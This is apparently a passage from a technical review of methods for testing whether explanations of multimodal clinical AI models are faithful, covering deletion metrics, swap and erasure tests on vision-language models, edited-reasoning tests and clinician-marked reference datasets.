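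The note scores better than the film on both measures, but the measures can rank explanations differently. In the earlier example, either the phrase "known heart failure" or the enlarged heart is enough to raise the score by 1. Suppose that a low oxygen saturation adds another 0.5. If one explanation lists only the phrase, hiding the phrase doesn't change the score, and keeping only the phrase lowers it by 0.5. If a second explanation lists only the oxygen saturation, hiding that value lowers the score by 0.5, and keeping only that value lowers it by 1. The second explanation does better on comprehensiveness, and the first does better on sufficiency.

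Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals occur between these two measures and a third called infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the contributions predict and the actual change when the analyst alters the input. For the invented patient, hiding any one or two of the three modalities gives six comparisons. The Shapley values predict two of the six drops exactly and miss the other four by 0.5. The removal method's figures predict five exactly and miss the sixth, with film and note both hidden, by 1.0. The average squared error is 0.17 in both cases. Adding a seventh comparison, with everything hidden, gives the Shapley values the lower error (0.14 against 0.29). No three numbers could predict all seven drops, because the film and the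 note overlap.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that finding one correct measure cannot settle these disagreements. A faithful explanation describes the model accurately, but a list of important words could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that they are enough to produce it. The analyst has to decide which meaning the reader will assume. The invented patient's doctor has already read the note and wants to know whether the prediction would stand without it, so comprehensiveness is the relevant measure. A reviewer who checks only the highlighted items and assumes the rest didn't matter needs sufficiency.

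Saifullah and colleagues ran 17 measures on 13 explanation methods and judged two of the measures unsuitable. One was a yes/no test of whether the score changed steadily as units were removed, and the result was usually "no" because slight noise was enough to fail it. The other, a version of infidelity, gave nearly identical scores to almost all the methods. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency because an earlier comparison with four other measures found that they give better scores to more faithful explanations and take little compute.

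### Repeated runs and random weights

To measure how much an explanation varies with its random masks, the analyst repeats it with new masks and calculates the Spearman rank correlation between the runs. For n units whose ranks differ by d between two runs, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

With five ranked units, swapping the bottom two gives a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with the original ranking. Swapping the top two gives the same value but changes what a doctor reads first, so the analyst should also report how often the same units rank highest. High stability doesn't make an explanation faithful, since a method that always highlighted the center of the film would be perfectly stable.

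A different check is to randomize the model's weights. Earlier research, which *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* cites, found that some methods produce plausible maps that hardly depend on the model. A map might follow the edges of the ribs and heart, for example, whatever the network has learned. The check has four steps:

1. Copy the model and replace its trained weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer from the output backward.
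2. Explain the same prediction again with the same units, filler and masks.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the two explanations, keeping the signs.
4. Repeat with several sets of random weights.

The correlation between a trained model's explanation and a random model's explanation of the same input should be close to zero. If it is high, the explanation mostly reflects the input and not what the model learned. The analyst should compare the scores numerically rather than judge the heatmaps by eye. Superpixels follow the outlines in the image, so even random scores can look anatomical, and normalizing a heatmap hides how small a random model's values are.

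Surrogate methods such as LEMON are fitted only to the model's outputs, so they will usually pass this check, but they can still rank the evidence wrongly. The check is more useful for Grad-CAM and attention maps, which combine values from inside the network.

### LEMON against DIME and MM-SHAP

Qin and colleagues compared LEMON with the two other multimodal methods on questions about everyday photographs. They explained predictions from CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, and LXMERT, a transformer that picks an answer to a question. The deletion test used 20 steps.

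| Model | Method | AOPC (higher is better) | Stability (ρ) | Model calls | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | DIME | 1.279 | 0.920 | 180,857 | 61.3 |
| CLIP | MM-SHAP | 0.757 | 0.716 | 96,030 | 9.8 |
| CLIP | LEMON | 1.099 | 0.679 | 2,714 | 7.5 |
| LXMERT | DIME | 1.412 | 0.554 | 263,610 | 42.6 |
| LXMERT | MM-SHAP | 0.991 | 0.688 | 103,622 | 30.7 |
| LXMERT | LEMON | 1.373 | 0.602 | 5,126 | 20.6 |

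LEMON needs far less computation than DIME and comes close to it on deletion, especially for LXMERT. But LEMON is the least stable of the three methods on CLIP. On LXMERT, DIME is the least stable and LEMON ranks second.

The call counts are probably running totals rather than calls per explanation. LEMON drew 800 masked inputs for each question, which doesn't match either of its counts, and the standard deviation is about 57% of the mean in all six rows, as it would be if the counter was never reset between questions. The ratios between methods, which range from 20 to 67, should still hold if the counting was the same for each, but the speedups are much smaller. LEMON was 8 times as fast as DIME on CLIP and twice as fast on LXMERT, and only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as MM-SHAP.

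The differences in AOPC are also less certain than they look. On CLIP, the averages for LEMON and DIME differed by 0.18, while the standard deviation across questions was about 2.8 for each. LEMON and DIME used the same superpixels and filler, but MM-SHAP used its own recommended settings, so part of its lower score may come from its different units.

Qin and colleagues did not compare LEMON with DIME on clinical data. For the chest model CaMCheX, they tested only LEMON, comparing its heatmaps with radiologists' markings but running no deletion test. These results don't show whether LEMON would stay close to DIME on a model that uses films, notes and vital signs.

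### Tree-of-Evidence

Deletion tests score an explanation after another method has produced it. *Tree-of-Evidence* (Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the test to produce the explanation, by searching directly for a small set of evidence that reproduces the model's prediction. The main data cover 74,829 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at a Boston hospital. One task is to predict from the first 24 hours whether the patient will die in the hospital.

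1. **Evidence units.** The software cuts the vital signs and blood results into 24 hourly windows and the radiology reports into chunks of about three sentences.
2. **Predictors.** One network learns from the hourly data and another from the report chunks, each with all its evidence visible. The model adds their log-odds, which is late fusion.
3. **Selectors.** The researchers freeze the predictors and train a small network for each modality to score how useful each unit is. Choosing the top few units is all-or-nothing, which gives no gradient to learn from, so training uses the hard choice to make the prediction and a smooth approximation of it to adjust the selector.
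4. **Beam search.** The search starts with no evidence and adds one unit at a time from those that the selectors rank highest. After each addition it keeps the eight best sets. It stops when a set supports the prediction strongly enough or after ten steps.

The search ranks each set m by

score(m) = C + λS − μK

C is the probability that the model gives its original prediction when it receives only that set. S is 1 minus the difference between C and the original probability, and K is the number of units. Nnamdi and colleagues set λ to 1 and μ to 0.05.

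The invented patient's scores show how this works if the film is always visible and the note and vital signs each count as one unit. The film alone gives a probability of 38% and a search score of 0.99. Adding the vital signs would raise the score to 1.03 and adding the note would raise it to 1.64, so the search adds the note first. Adding the vital signs next raises the score to 1.67. They raise the probability by only 4 points, but that increase counts in both C and S, which is just enough to outweigh the penalty for another unit.

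The film is always visible in this example because Nnamdi and colleagues treat it that way. Chest films enter their model as a list of findings from the most recent film, and electrocardiograms as machine measurements. Both are fixed context, and the search can't select them as evidence. Nnamdi and colleagues reason that they describe the patient's background condition, while the vital signs and reports show what is changing. For the invented patient, however, the film is new evidence, and a doctor couldn't tell from the explanation whether the prediction came from it. The model also always receives the fixed context along with the selected units, so some of the units' apparent sufficiency may come from context that the explanation doesn't list.

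With all its data, the model predicted in-hospital death with an AUROC of 0.806. The table shows its AUROC with only the selected units, and the average absolute difference between its predicted probabilities and the original ones.

| Units kept | AUROC: Tree-of-Evidence | AUROC: SHAP | AUROC: LIME | Error: Tree-of-Evidence | Error: SHAP | Error: LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
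| 1 | 0.783 | 0.764 | 0.564 | 9.6 points | 12.3 points | 22.9 points |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.801 | 0.695 | 4.0 points | 3.9 points | 17.1 points |
| 10 | 0.803 | 0.802 | 0.743 | 3.5 points | 2.4 points | 12.6 points |

With five units, Tree-of-Evidence kept at least 98% of the full AUROC on all four MIMIC-IV tasks. SHAP matched it at five units and had a smaller error at ten, so searching has an advantage only for very short explanations. The search added about 13 milliseconds per patient.

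The search did worse on comprehensiveness. Hiding the five units it chose lowered the model's confidence by 0.111 on average, compared with 0.136 for the selectors' five top-ranked units, which were chosen without a search. Those top-ranked units were worse at reproducing the prediction, with an error of 8.1 points. The search optimizes sufficiency, so it can stop once it has enough evidence and omit units that duplicate it. Its sufficiency scores are good partly because it optimizes the same quantity that the test measures. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) found that even trying random sets of words and keeping the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons.

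In one of Nnamdi and colleagues' cases, the model gave a patient an 86% risk of death. The search selected eight hourly windows, then added a report chunk about alveolar edema and volume overload. They present the chunk as clinical context for the vital signs. But adding it lowered the probability from 0.840 to 0.833, so the chunk makes the explanation more plausible without showing that the model relied on it. Reports contributed little in general. Five units from the reports alone gave an AUROC of 0.559, compared with 0.788 from the hourly data alone.

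Nnamdi and colleagues also suggest treating a failed search as a warning that the prediction may be wrong. Among patients whom the model predicted would die, the search ran out of steps for 30.2% of the wrong predictions and 7.2% of the correct ones. Part of this difference may reflect the model's lower confidence in its wrong predictions. The search stops early only if the selected units give the predicted outcome a probability of about 90%, which is unlikely when the full prediction is well below that.

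Tree-of-Evidence has so far worked only on late-fusion models and would need a redesign for CaMCheX.

### Masked inputs the model has never seen

All of these tests except weight randomization have the same problem with unnatural inputs as the masking methods. The score may fall because the evidence is gone or because the input is strange, and the test can't distinguish the two causes. Tree-of-Evidence, for example, trained its predictors with every hour visible and then had them predict from only one or five hours.

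A method called ROAR removes the highest-ranked features from the whole dataset and trains a new model on what is left, so the new model has seen such gaps in training. If the new model is less accurate, the removed features carried information. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a further problem, found in work on a later method called ROAD. The shape of the removed area can itself reveal the class. For example, a gray patch in the outline of an enlarged heart still shows that the heart is enlarged. ROAD fills in the gaps instead of retraining the model.

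Hase and colleagues reject the usual form of the objection. They argue that a drop in confidence is unambiguous for one trained model, because the analyst replaced some features and that model's prediction changed. Whether a model trained on such inputs would have predicted differently is a question about another model. On this view, ROAR measures which features are useful for the task, but it doesn't explain why the hospital's model gave the invented patient 77%.

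They still think unfamiliar inputs are a problem, for a different reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data. If the model never saw a blank film in training, its score for one depends largely on its random starting weights and settings its developers chose. Two copies trained from different starting weights could agree on every real patient and still give different explanations.

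One solution is to include masked inputs in training. For each training text, this method adds a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5% to 50% of the words. Across six datasets, it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the models much better at handling masked text, by up to 22.9 points. Scores on the explanation tests often got worse. In the experiments that picked the best of many random sets, comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by up to 24 points. Ordinary models had scored high partly because they react erratically to strange inputs, which makes it easy to find words whose removal sends the confidence to 0 or 1. The method changes the model, so an analyst can't use it on a product that a hospital has already bought.

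Testers can choose better filler for any model. Hase and colleagues found that language models coped best when a hidden word was replaced with the standard placeholder or when the model was instructed to ignore it. Filling in plausible words was often more than 10 points worse than the best option. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) also uses softer versions of both ERASER measures, which mask part of each word's embedding according to the word's importance instead of removing the word. For images, *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) computes noise separately for each picture to keep it close to the training data.

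Saifullah and colleagues choose a filler for each modality by hiding random units with each candidate and keeping the one that lowers the model's accuracy least. For one model, they chose an average image for pictures and the hidden-word placeholder for text. This method assumes that all fillers remove the same information, so any extra loss of accuracy comes from the filled input being unfamiliar to the model. The assumption fails for a filler that leaves some information behind, such as a light blur, which would lower accuracy less because the model can still use the evidence.

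The invented patient's model was trained on records with the placeholder for a missing note, but not on films with gray superpixels, so a deletion test on superpixels of her film is less reliable than one on whole modalities. The analyst can check the result by hiding the same number of randomly chosen superpixels. If that lowers the score almost as much as hiding the top-ranked ones, the test gives little support to the heatmap.

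## Explanations that a vision-language model writes itself

A vision-language model answers in text, so a doctor can ask it to explain its answer. For the invented patient it might write, "Hazy opacities in both lower lungs and an enlarged heart suggest pulmonary edema." Every part of that sentence is true of her film, but the model might have based its answer on something else.

An attribution measures the model, for example by how much its score drops when the analyst hides the note, whereas a written rationale is more output from the same model. The model generates the rationale one word or word fragment at a time by choosing likely continuations of the text so far, and nothing in this process makes the words describe the computation behind the answer. If the model chose edema because of the phrase "known heart failure" in the note, it could still write about haze in the image, because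 people usually justify a diagnosis of edema that way. Reasoning written before the answer, known as a chain of thought, might have influenced the answer, but a rationale written afterward can't have.

Software can check a language model's description of an attribution table against the table itself. When a model explains its own answer, there is no such table, so testers have to change the inputs or the rationale and see how the answer is affected.

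### Swapping the text or the film

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,000 frontal chest X-rays with accompanying text from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection. Half the patients had exactly one of five findings, including edema, and half had none. The models had to classify each X-ray as normal or abnormal, so guessing would score 0.50.

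The text swap replaced only the patient's text, using text from a patient with the opposite label. The image swap did the same with the film. Both tests counted the original patient's label as correct, so a high score after an image swap means that the model ignored the new film.

| Model | Both inputs | Text swapped | Film swapped | Text only | Film only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
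| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

GPT-5's answer matched the label of the text it received 82% to 83% of the time, whichever film came with the text and even when there was no film. Despite its medical training, MedGemma also relied more on the text than on the film. Its score fell from 0.76 to 0.28 when the text was swapped, but only to 0.72 when the film was swapped. An instruction to put the image ahead of the text made no meaningful difference.

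Restrepo and colleagues also report the negative flip rate, the share of originally correct answers that become wrong after a change:

negative flip rate = (correct before and wrong after) / (correct before)

The 62% reported for GPT-5 with swapped text doesn't fit the reported accuracies. If accuracy falls from 0.83 to 0.18, at least 65% of all 1,000 cases went from right to wrong, which is at least 78% of the originally correct ones. Both percentages are above 62%. The accuracies are safer to rely on.

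A second experiment added up to five older reports to each case, on subjects such as the brain or the knee. GPT-5's score fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, while LLaVA 1.5's fell from 0.79 to 0.66. One of the added reports was relevant, because it described an earlier chest film whose result contradicted the current one.

### Could leaked labels explain the result?

The answer depends on what text the models received, which the paper describes inconsistently. It defines the text as the "clinical indication/history" in one place, but elsewhere it refers to a radiology report that describes the findings. The labels came from CheXpert, a program that extracts findings from radiology reports. If the models received those reports, the text already stated the findings they had to predict.

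These results don't settle the question. Shahid and Iqbal measured AUROCs of 0.749 from indications and 0.979 from the report sections the labels came from. If the models' output scores are roughly normally distributed, these AUROCs correspond to accuracies of about 68% and 92% on an evenly split sample. GPT-5's 83% from text alone falls between them, but the datasets and tasks differ. Restrepo and colleagues' example of a swapped text is a history that describes a pleural effusion, a target finding that appears in very few of Shahid and Iqbal's indications.

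Leakage could therefore explain much of the high text-only score and why adding the film didn't improve it. It can't explain why the models followed swapped text, since that text was wrong. But following the text is less alarming if it was a radiologist's report, because many doctors would also trust a report over their own reading of a film.

Following the text can also be sensible when the text is the better source. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from text alone (odds of about 4.9 to 1) and 67% of the time from the film alone (2 to 1). If the two disagree and their errors are independent, the text is right about 71% of the time. The swap creates only cases in which the text is wrong. Still, some films must have been much clearer than others, and a reader who weighed each one would have overruled the text on the clear ones, which GPT-5 almost never did.

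*MC-CXR* (2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on full reports. Across ten models, misleading versions of the clinical indication changed 45.6% of answers. When misleading text of any kind changed an answer, the new answer matched the misleading label 74.6% of the time, compared with 17.6% for misleading images. The images therefore disrupted answers without steering them toward a particular diagnosis.

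A second image can also change what a model writes about the first. In *Trick-or-Treat* (2026), three frontier models described abnormalities that weren't in a clinical photograph, and adding a chest X-ray could make this more common. When the X-ray showed enlarged lymph nodes, one model wrongly described reddish, slightly raised patches on the shins. Both findings can occur in sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, so the false one made the model's rationale more convincing.

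### Mirage reasoning

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images without attaching any. They call an answer a "mirage" if it describes the missing image without any sign of doubt. This differs from ordinary hallucination, which adds false details to a real input.

Asadi and colleagues' test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions from 20 categories. On average, the tested models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described images that had not been provided more than 60% of the time. With the kind of extra instructions that testers often add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image. "Normal" was among its most common answers, but it diagnosed diseases more often overall, including heart attacks and melanoma. If an image fails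 to upload, the doctor could receive a detailed description of a disease.

The models also answered many test questions correctly without the images, keeping 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. Testers who ask a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need an image will therefore miss some of them.

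In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest films, without the films. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the frontier models and scored over 10 points higher than radiologists on average. It also wrote explanations that could look like a radiologist's. The model had learned patterns in how the questions were written, so its score doesn't mean that it could diagnose patients. The experiment shows that a model can write a convincing description of a film without seeing one. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images.

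Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to training. They compare the best model that uses the image V with the best model that ignores it. For question Q and answer A, the difference in training error is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. If the question nearly gives the answer away, the difference is close to zero, and training hardly favors the model that looks. Training data also rarely contain a blank or wrong image, so the model never learns to decline.

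Retraining ten open-weight models to decline when the image was blank or wrong reduced how often they answered as if the image fitted, from 45–88% of such cases to 3–18%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images of the right type, such as another patient's chest film. Its refusals of valid images rose from 2.6% to 14.8%.

### Changing the image and keeping the question

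Comparing answers to altered images shows whether a model uses more than the question. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, replace the image in four ways:

- A blank gray image removes all the content.
- A shuffled image keeps the local texture but destroys the anatomy.
- An absent image leaves only the question.
- A look-alike is the most similar image in the collection that has a different answer attached.

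They tested a general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and three versions of it with further training, on 400 medical questions.

| Model | Real image | Blank | Shuffled | Absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| Trained on medical text questions | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Trained on medical image questions | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% |

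The third model was trained on questions with images, but removing the image lowered its score by only 4 points, compared with 22 for the original model. Its training had mostly made it better at answering without the image. Zafar and colleagues built CORAL by rewarding the model when a look-alike image changed its answer. CORAL was more accurate, but it gave the same answer to real and shuffled images 70% of the time, up from 52% for the original model.

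In a larger test, which didn't include CORAL, look-alike images lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical questions and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers chose the look-alikes. Each image has its own question, and a look-alike whose question has a different answer could still have the same answer to the original question.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by replacing each film with another patient's, once with a film that has the same label for the finding in the question and once with a film that has the opposite label. A model that reads films should keep its answer when the label is the same and change it when the label is opposite. The paper's swap specificity premium is the share of correct answers that change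 with an opposite-label film, minus the share that change with a same-label film.

The three vision-language models that used the image changed 48% to 54% of their correct answers when the film was swapped for one with the opposite label, and 22% to 26% when the new film had the same label, a difference of 23 to 31 points. They therefore kept about half of their correct answers when the film no longer supported them, even though they had no doctor's note to draw on. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. A text-only model scored 91.8% on a set of questions in which every finding was present, because it usually said yes.

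### Erasing the finding

These studies used models from before the current generation. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. They used software to replace lesions with plausible tissue. As a control, they filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. Without the control, a model that answered "absent" whenever it detected an edit would seem to read the image well.

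None of the nine reported a finding on a blank image, and all of them asked for a better one, which the instructions allowed. Blank images alone are therefore no longer a demanding test. On erased images, the models still reported the finding 41% to 62% of the time:

| Model | Correct when the lesion was there | Still reported it after erasure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% |
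| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% |

Some of these reports may be correct. Specialists checked 36 images from which the finding had been erased and still saw it in 16. On the 20 they accepted as clear, the nine models reported the finding 43% of the time. Some questions also asked only whether there was any abnormality, and a different abnormality could have remained in the image.

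Gurram and colleagues trained a small model on control images and images with lesions erased, and it wrongly reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions as still present. On pairs of unedited colonoscopy images from the same patient, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than the model they started from, so learning to handle edited images may not carry over to unedited ones.

The study also left out widespread chest findings, which are hard to erase, so it provides little evidence about edema. The models received no clinical notes, so the study doesn't show whether the newer models would still follow a swapped note as GPT-5 did.

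### Editing the stated reasoning

CoT-Mediate tests the rationale itself. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, applied it to two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, using questions about radiology images:

1. The model answers a question and writes its reasoning.
2. Another language model changes one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as "enlarged" to "normal", and states which answer the new version implies.
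3. The researchers keep the cases in which that answer differs from the model's own.
4. They give the model the edited reasoning and check whether it switches to the implied answer.

If the answer changes after the edit, it may depend on the reasoning, or the model may simply be following text it was given. To tell these apart, Bhowal and colleagues deliver the same edit in two ways. Re-prompting presents it as outside evidence, with an instruction to trust it. Prefix-forcing puts it where the model's own reasoning would be, and the model then writes only the answer.

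| Model | Switched after re-prompting | Switched after prefix-forcing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-Med | 33.3% | 73.5% |
| MedGemma | 55.9% | 61.6% |

Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the changes in answers come from the clinical detail. Removing the instruction to trust the evidence cut MedGemma's changed answers from 55.9% to 46.9%, so about a sixth of them came from the instruction. Removing it made no clear difference to LLaVA-Med.

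The next test kept the text identical and changed only its stated source. MedGemma followed text attributed to a "senior radiologist" slightly more often than text attributed to a "medical student". LLaVA-Med treated both sources alike but was much less likely to follow text labeled "your own earlier finding". It adopted the implied answer in 16.0% of those cases, compared with 73.5% when the same text replaced its own reasoning. Telling a model that it wrote something is therefore a poor substitute for prefix-forcing, which usually requires access to the model's weights.

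Bhowal and colleagues conclude that both models use their stated reasoning in most cases. The reasoning may still not come from the image. A model could write "enlarged heart" because the note mentions heart failure, base its answer on those words, and still pass the test. When a gray image replaced the real one, both models followed the edited text even more often.

Edits to which side of the body was affected influenced the answer least. Even with prefix-forcing, the answer followed only 17% of these edits in LLaVA-Med and 47% in MedGemma, though each percentage is based on fewer than 40 questions. The answer followed 86% and 74%, respectively, of edits to whether a finding was present.

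### Listing diagnoses and choosing one

A rationale can mention all the right diagnoses and still support the wrong one. *MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had models list possible diagnoses and then choose the final one from several options, and measured the two steps separately. It used 452 difficult published cases, with an average of about eight images each. Two senior physicians completed the same steps for the English cases.

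| | Right diagnosis on the list | Right diagnosis chosen | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior physicians | 77.1% | 72.1% | 5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.6% | 60.5% | 28 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.9% | 64.6% | 20 points |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 73.6% | 49.9% | 24 points |

The choice is what the invented patient's doctor needs help with, since any doctor would already have edema and pneumonia on the list.

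Part of the models' difficulty was reading the images. When Chen and colleagues replaced the images with experts' written findings, accuracy on the final choice rose by 11 to 19 points. Removing the medical history and examination findings also raised accuracy by 0.5 to 7 points in the three small models they tried this on, which suggests that this text was distracting the models from more useful evidence.

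The gap may overstate the difference between models and doctors. The wrong options came from GPT-5's lists of possible diagnoses, so they probably misled language models more than physicians. GPT-5 also judged whether the right diagnosis was on each list.

### A test for a hospital's own cases

A hospital can run the swap test on past patients before relying on a model's explanations:

1. Choose 100 patients with edema and 100 with pneumonia, leaving out those with both. Take the diagnoses from a review of the whole stay, not from the words of the radiology report.
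2. Keep only films that two radiologists, reading without the note, confidently assign to the right diagnosis. On an ambiguous film, following the note may be the correct thing to do.
3. Give the model only what existed when the doctor had to decide. Ask whether edema or pneumonia is more likely, and why.
4. Run the original inputs twice, to see how often the answer changes by chance.
5. Swap the note for one from a patient with the same diagnosis, then for one with the other diagnosis. Do the same with the film. Match age, sex and the type of film, because Lotfinia and colleagues' premiums shrank when they compared only films taken from the same view.
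6. Remove the film, and separately the note.

Suppose the model gets 160 of the 200 right at first. The results might be:

| Change | Correct answers that became wrong |
| --- | --- |
| None (second run) | 6 (4%) |
| Note, same diagnosis | 16 (10%) |
| Note, other diagnosis | 112 (70%) |
| Film, same diagnosis | 20 (13%) |
| Film, other diagnosis | 36 (23%) |

The negative flip rate for a misleading note is 70%. Subtracting the rates in the same-diagnosis rows gives the effect of the diagnosis itself, which is 60 points for the note and 10 for the film. With 160 cases, the film's effect is uncertain by up to about 9 points either way, so a hospital needs more patients to compare two models.

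The model's rationales need to be scored separately from its predictions. A radiologist who has seen only the film checks each finding the model reports on it. The most useful tests swap the note or remove the film. If the model reports an enlarged heart when the heart is normal whenever the note mentions heart failure, doctors shouldn't treat its description of the film as independent evidence. When the film is missing, the model should say so.

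The hospital should record the model's version, the prompt and the settings, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

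## Comparing explanations with the evidence clinicians mark

After testing an explanation against the model, an analyst can compare it with reference evidence marked by clinicians. For the invented patient, a radiologist might circle the haze in both lungs and the enlarged heart, and a physician might underline "known heart failure". Such markings take a lot of expert time, so few datasets contain them, and most of those cover only one kind of data.

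### Where the markings come from

*REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contains readings of 2,616 chest films from the MIMIC-CXR collection by five chest radiologists. For each film, the radiologist dictated a report, selected the abnormalities from a list, drew at least one ellipse around the evidence for each abnormality, and rated their certainty from "unlikely" (under 10%) to "consistent with" (over 90%). All five radiologists read the same 109 films, so their agreement can be measured, and each read about 500 others alone.

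The radiologists had no indication note, earlier films or side view, so the ellipses show what the frontal film alone supports. The list of abnormalities doesn't include pneumonia, only signs of it such as consolidation (lung tissue filled with something other than air). The radiologists' instructions were to label an ellipse with more than one abnormality if the area could be evidence of any of them. A radiologist could therefore label the haze on the invented patient's film as both edema and consolidation, and a heatmap that covers the haze would match the reference for both.

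*CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 103,592 recordings for 50,312 films. Its 501 readers were spread across 71 countries, and more than half were still in training. They explained their reasoning aloud while dragging a cursor over the areas they were discussing. The traces include areas that a reader checked and found normal. Two readers' traces overlapped about as much on films with no abnormality (a median of 62%) as on films with edema (64%), so much of the overlap comes from searching a film in a similar way. An analyst who wants evidence for edema should use only the cursor positions recorded while the reader was talking about edema, which is possible because the dataset links the cursor to the words.

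For text, *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) examines MDACE, a set of records from 302 hospital admissions. Professional medical coders, who assign the diagnosis codes that hospitals use for billing, marked the phrases that justify each code. One team marked only as much text as it needed to justify a code, and another marked all the evidence in the documents it read. In the documents both teams read, they assigned 331 of the same codes, but the short markings were a subset of the long ones for only 55 of these. Some marked phrases also make little sense alone. For example, one coder marked only "in the distant past" as evidence that a patient used to smoke.

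Open-XDDx is closer to a doctor's task than medical coding is, because coders justify a code already in the record instead of working out what is wrong with a patient. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Differential Diagnosis with Dual-Inference Large Language Models*, collected its 570 short notes from published medical exercises. Clinicians wrote the reasons for each possible diagnosis. A note has 4.6 diagnoses on average, with about three reasons each. The notes average about 114 words and are tidier than real ones. *DiReCT* (2024) has 511 notes with annotated reasoning, and the notes average more than 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments).

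There is very little reference evidence for measurements. In *Multimodal Explainability via Latent Shift applied to COVID-19 stratification*, Guarrasi, Tronchin and colleagues (2022) asked four radiologists to choose the most useful of 34 clinical variables for each of 96 COVID-19 patients. The radiologists also outlined the important areas of the chest X-ray and rated the importance of the X-ray and the clinical data from 1 to 5.

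| Dataset | Who marked the evidence | What they marked | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REFLACX | 5 radiologists | Ellipses on films | 2,616 films |
| CheXthought | 501 radiologists and trainees | Cursor traces with spoken reasoning | 50,312 films |
| MDACE | Professional coders | Phrases in hospital records | 302 admissions |
| Open-XDDx | Clinicians | Written reasons for each diagnosis | 570 notes |
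| COVID-19 study | 4 radiologists | Film areas, clinical variables and the importance of each modality | 96 patients |

None of these datasets has markings on a film, a note and vital signs for the same patient. Their markings are also mostly of evidence for a diagnosis. The invented patient's normal temperature is one of the best reasons to doubt pneumonia, but a clinician who marks only supporting evidence would leave it out. An explanation that correctly counts the temperature as evidence against pneumonia would then lose points.

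A hospital that wants to check explanations for patients like her could collect its own markings:

1. At least two clinicians mark each case separately, before they see the model's prediction or its explanation.
2. They mark the evidence for edema and the evidence for pneumonia separately, along with anything that counts against either.
3. A radiologist marks the film without the note, then again with it. The second set matches what the model received.
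4. The sample includes patients for whom the model was wrong.

### Scoring the overlap

Suppose an analyst divides a film into 100 cells, and clinicians mark 10 of them. The explanation's 20 highest-ranked cells include 8 of the 10. Three scores describe the match:

- Coverage is the fraction of the marked cells that the explanation found, 8/10 = 80%.
- Precision is the fraction of the explanation's cells that clinicians marked, 8/20 = 40%.
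- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of cells in both sets divided by the number in either, 8/(10 + 20 − 8) = 36%.

The next table compares this explanation with others on the same film.

| Explanation | Cells highlighted | Marked cells found | Coverage | Precision | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example | 20 | 8 | 80% | 40% | 36% |
| Only the clearest area | 4 | 4 | 40% | 100% | 40% |
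| Half the film | 50 | 10 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| The whole film | 100 | 10 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Random cells | 20 | 2 on average | 20% | 10% | about 7% |

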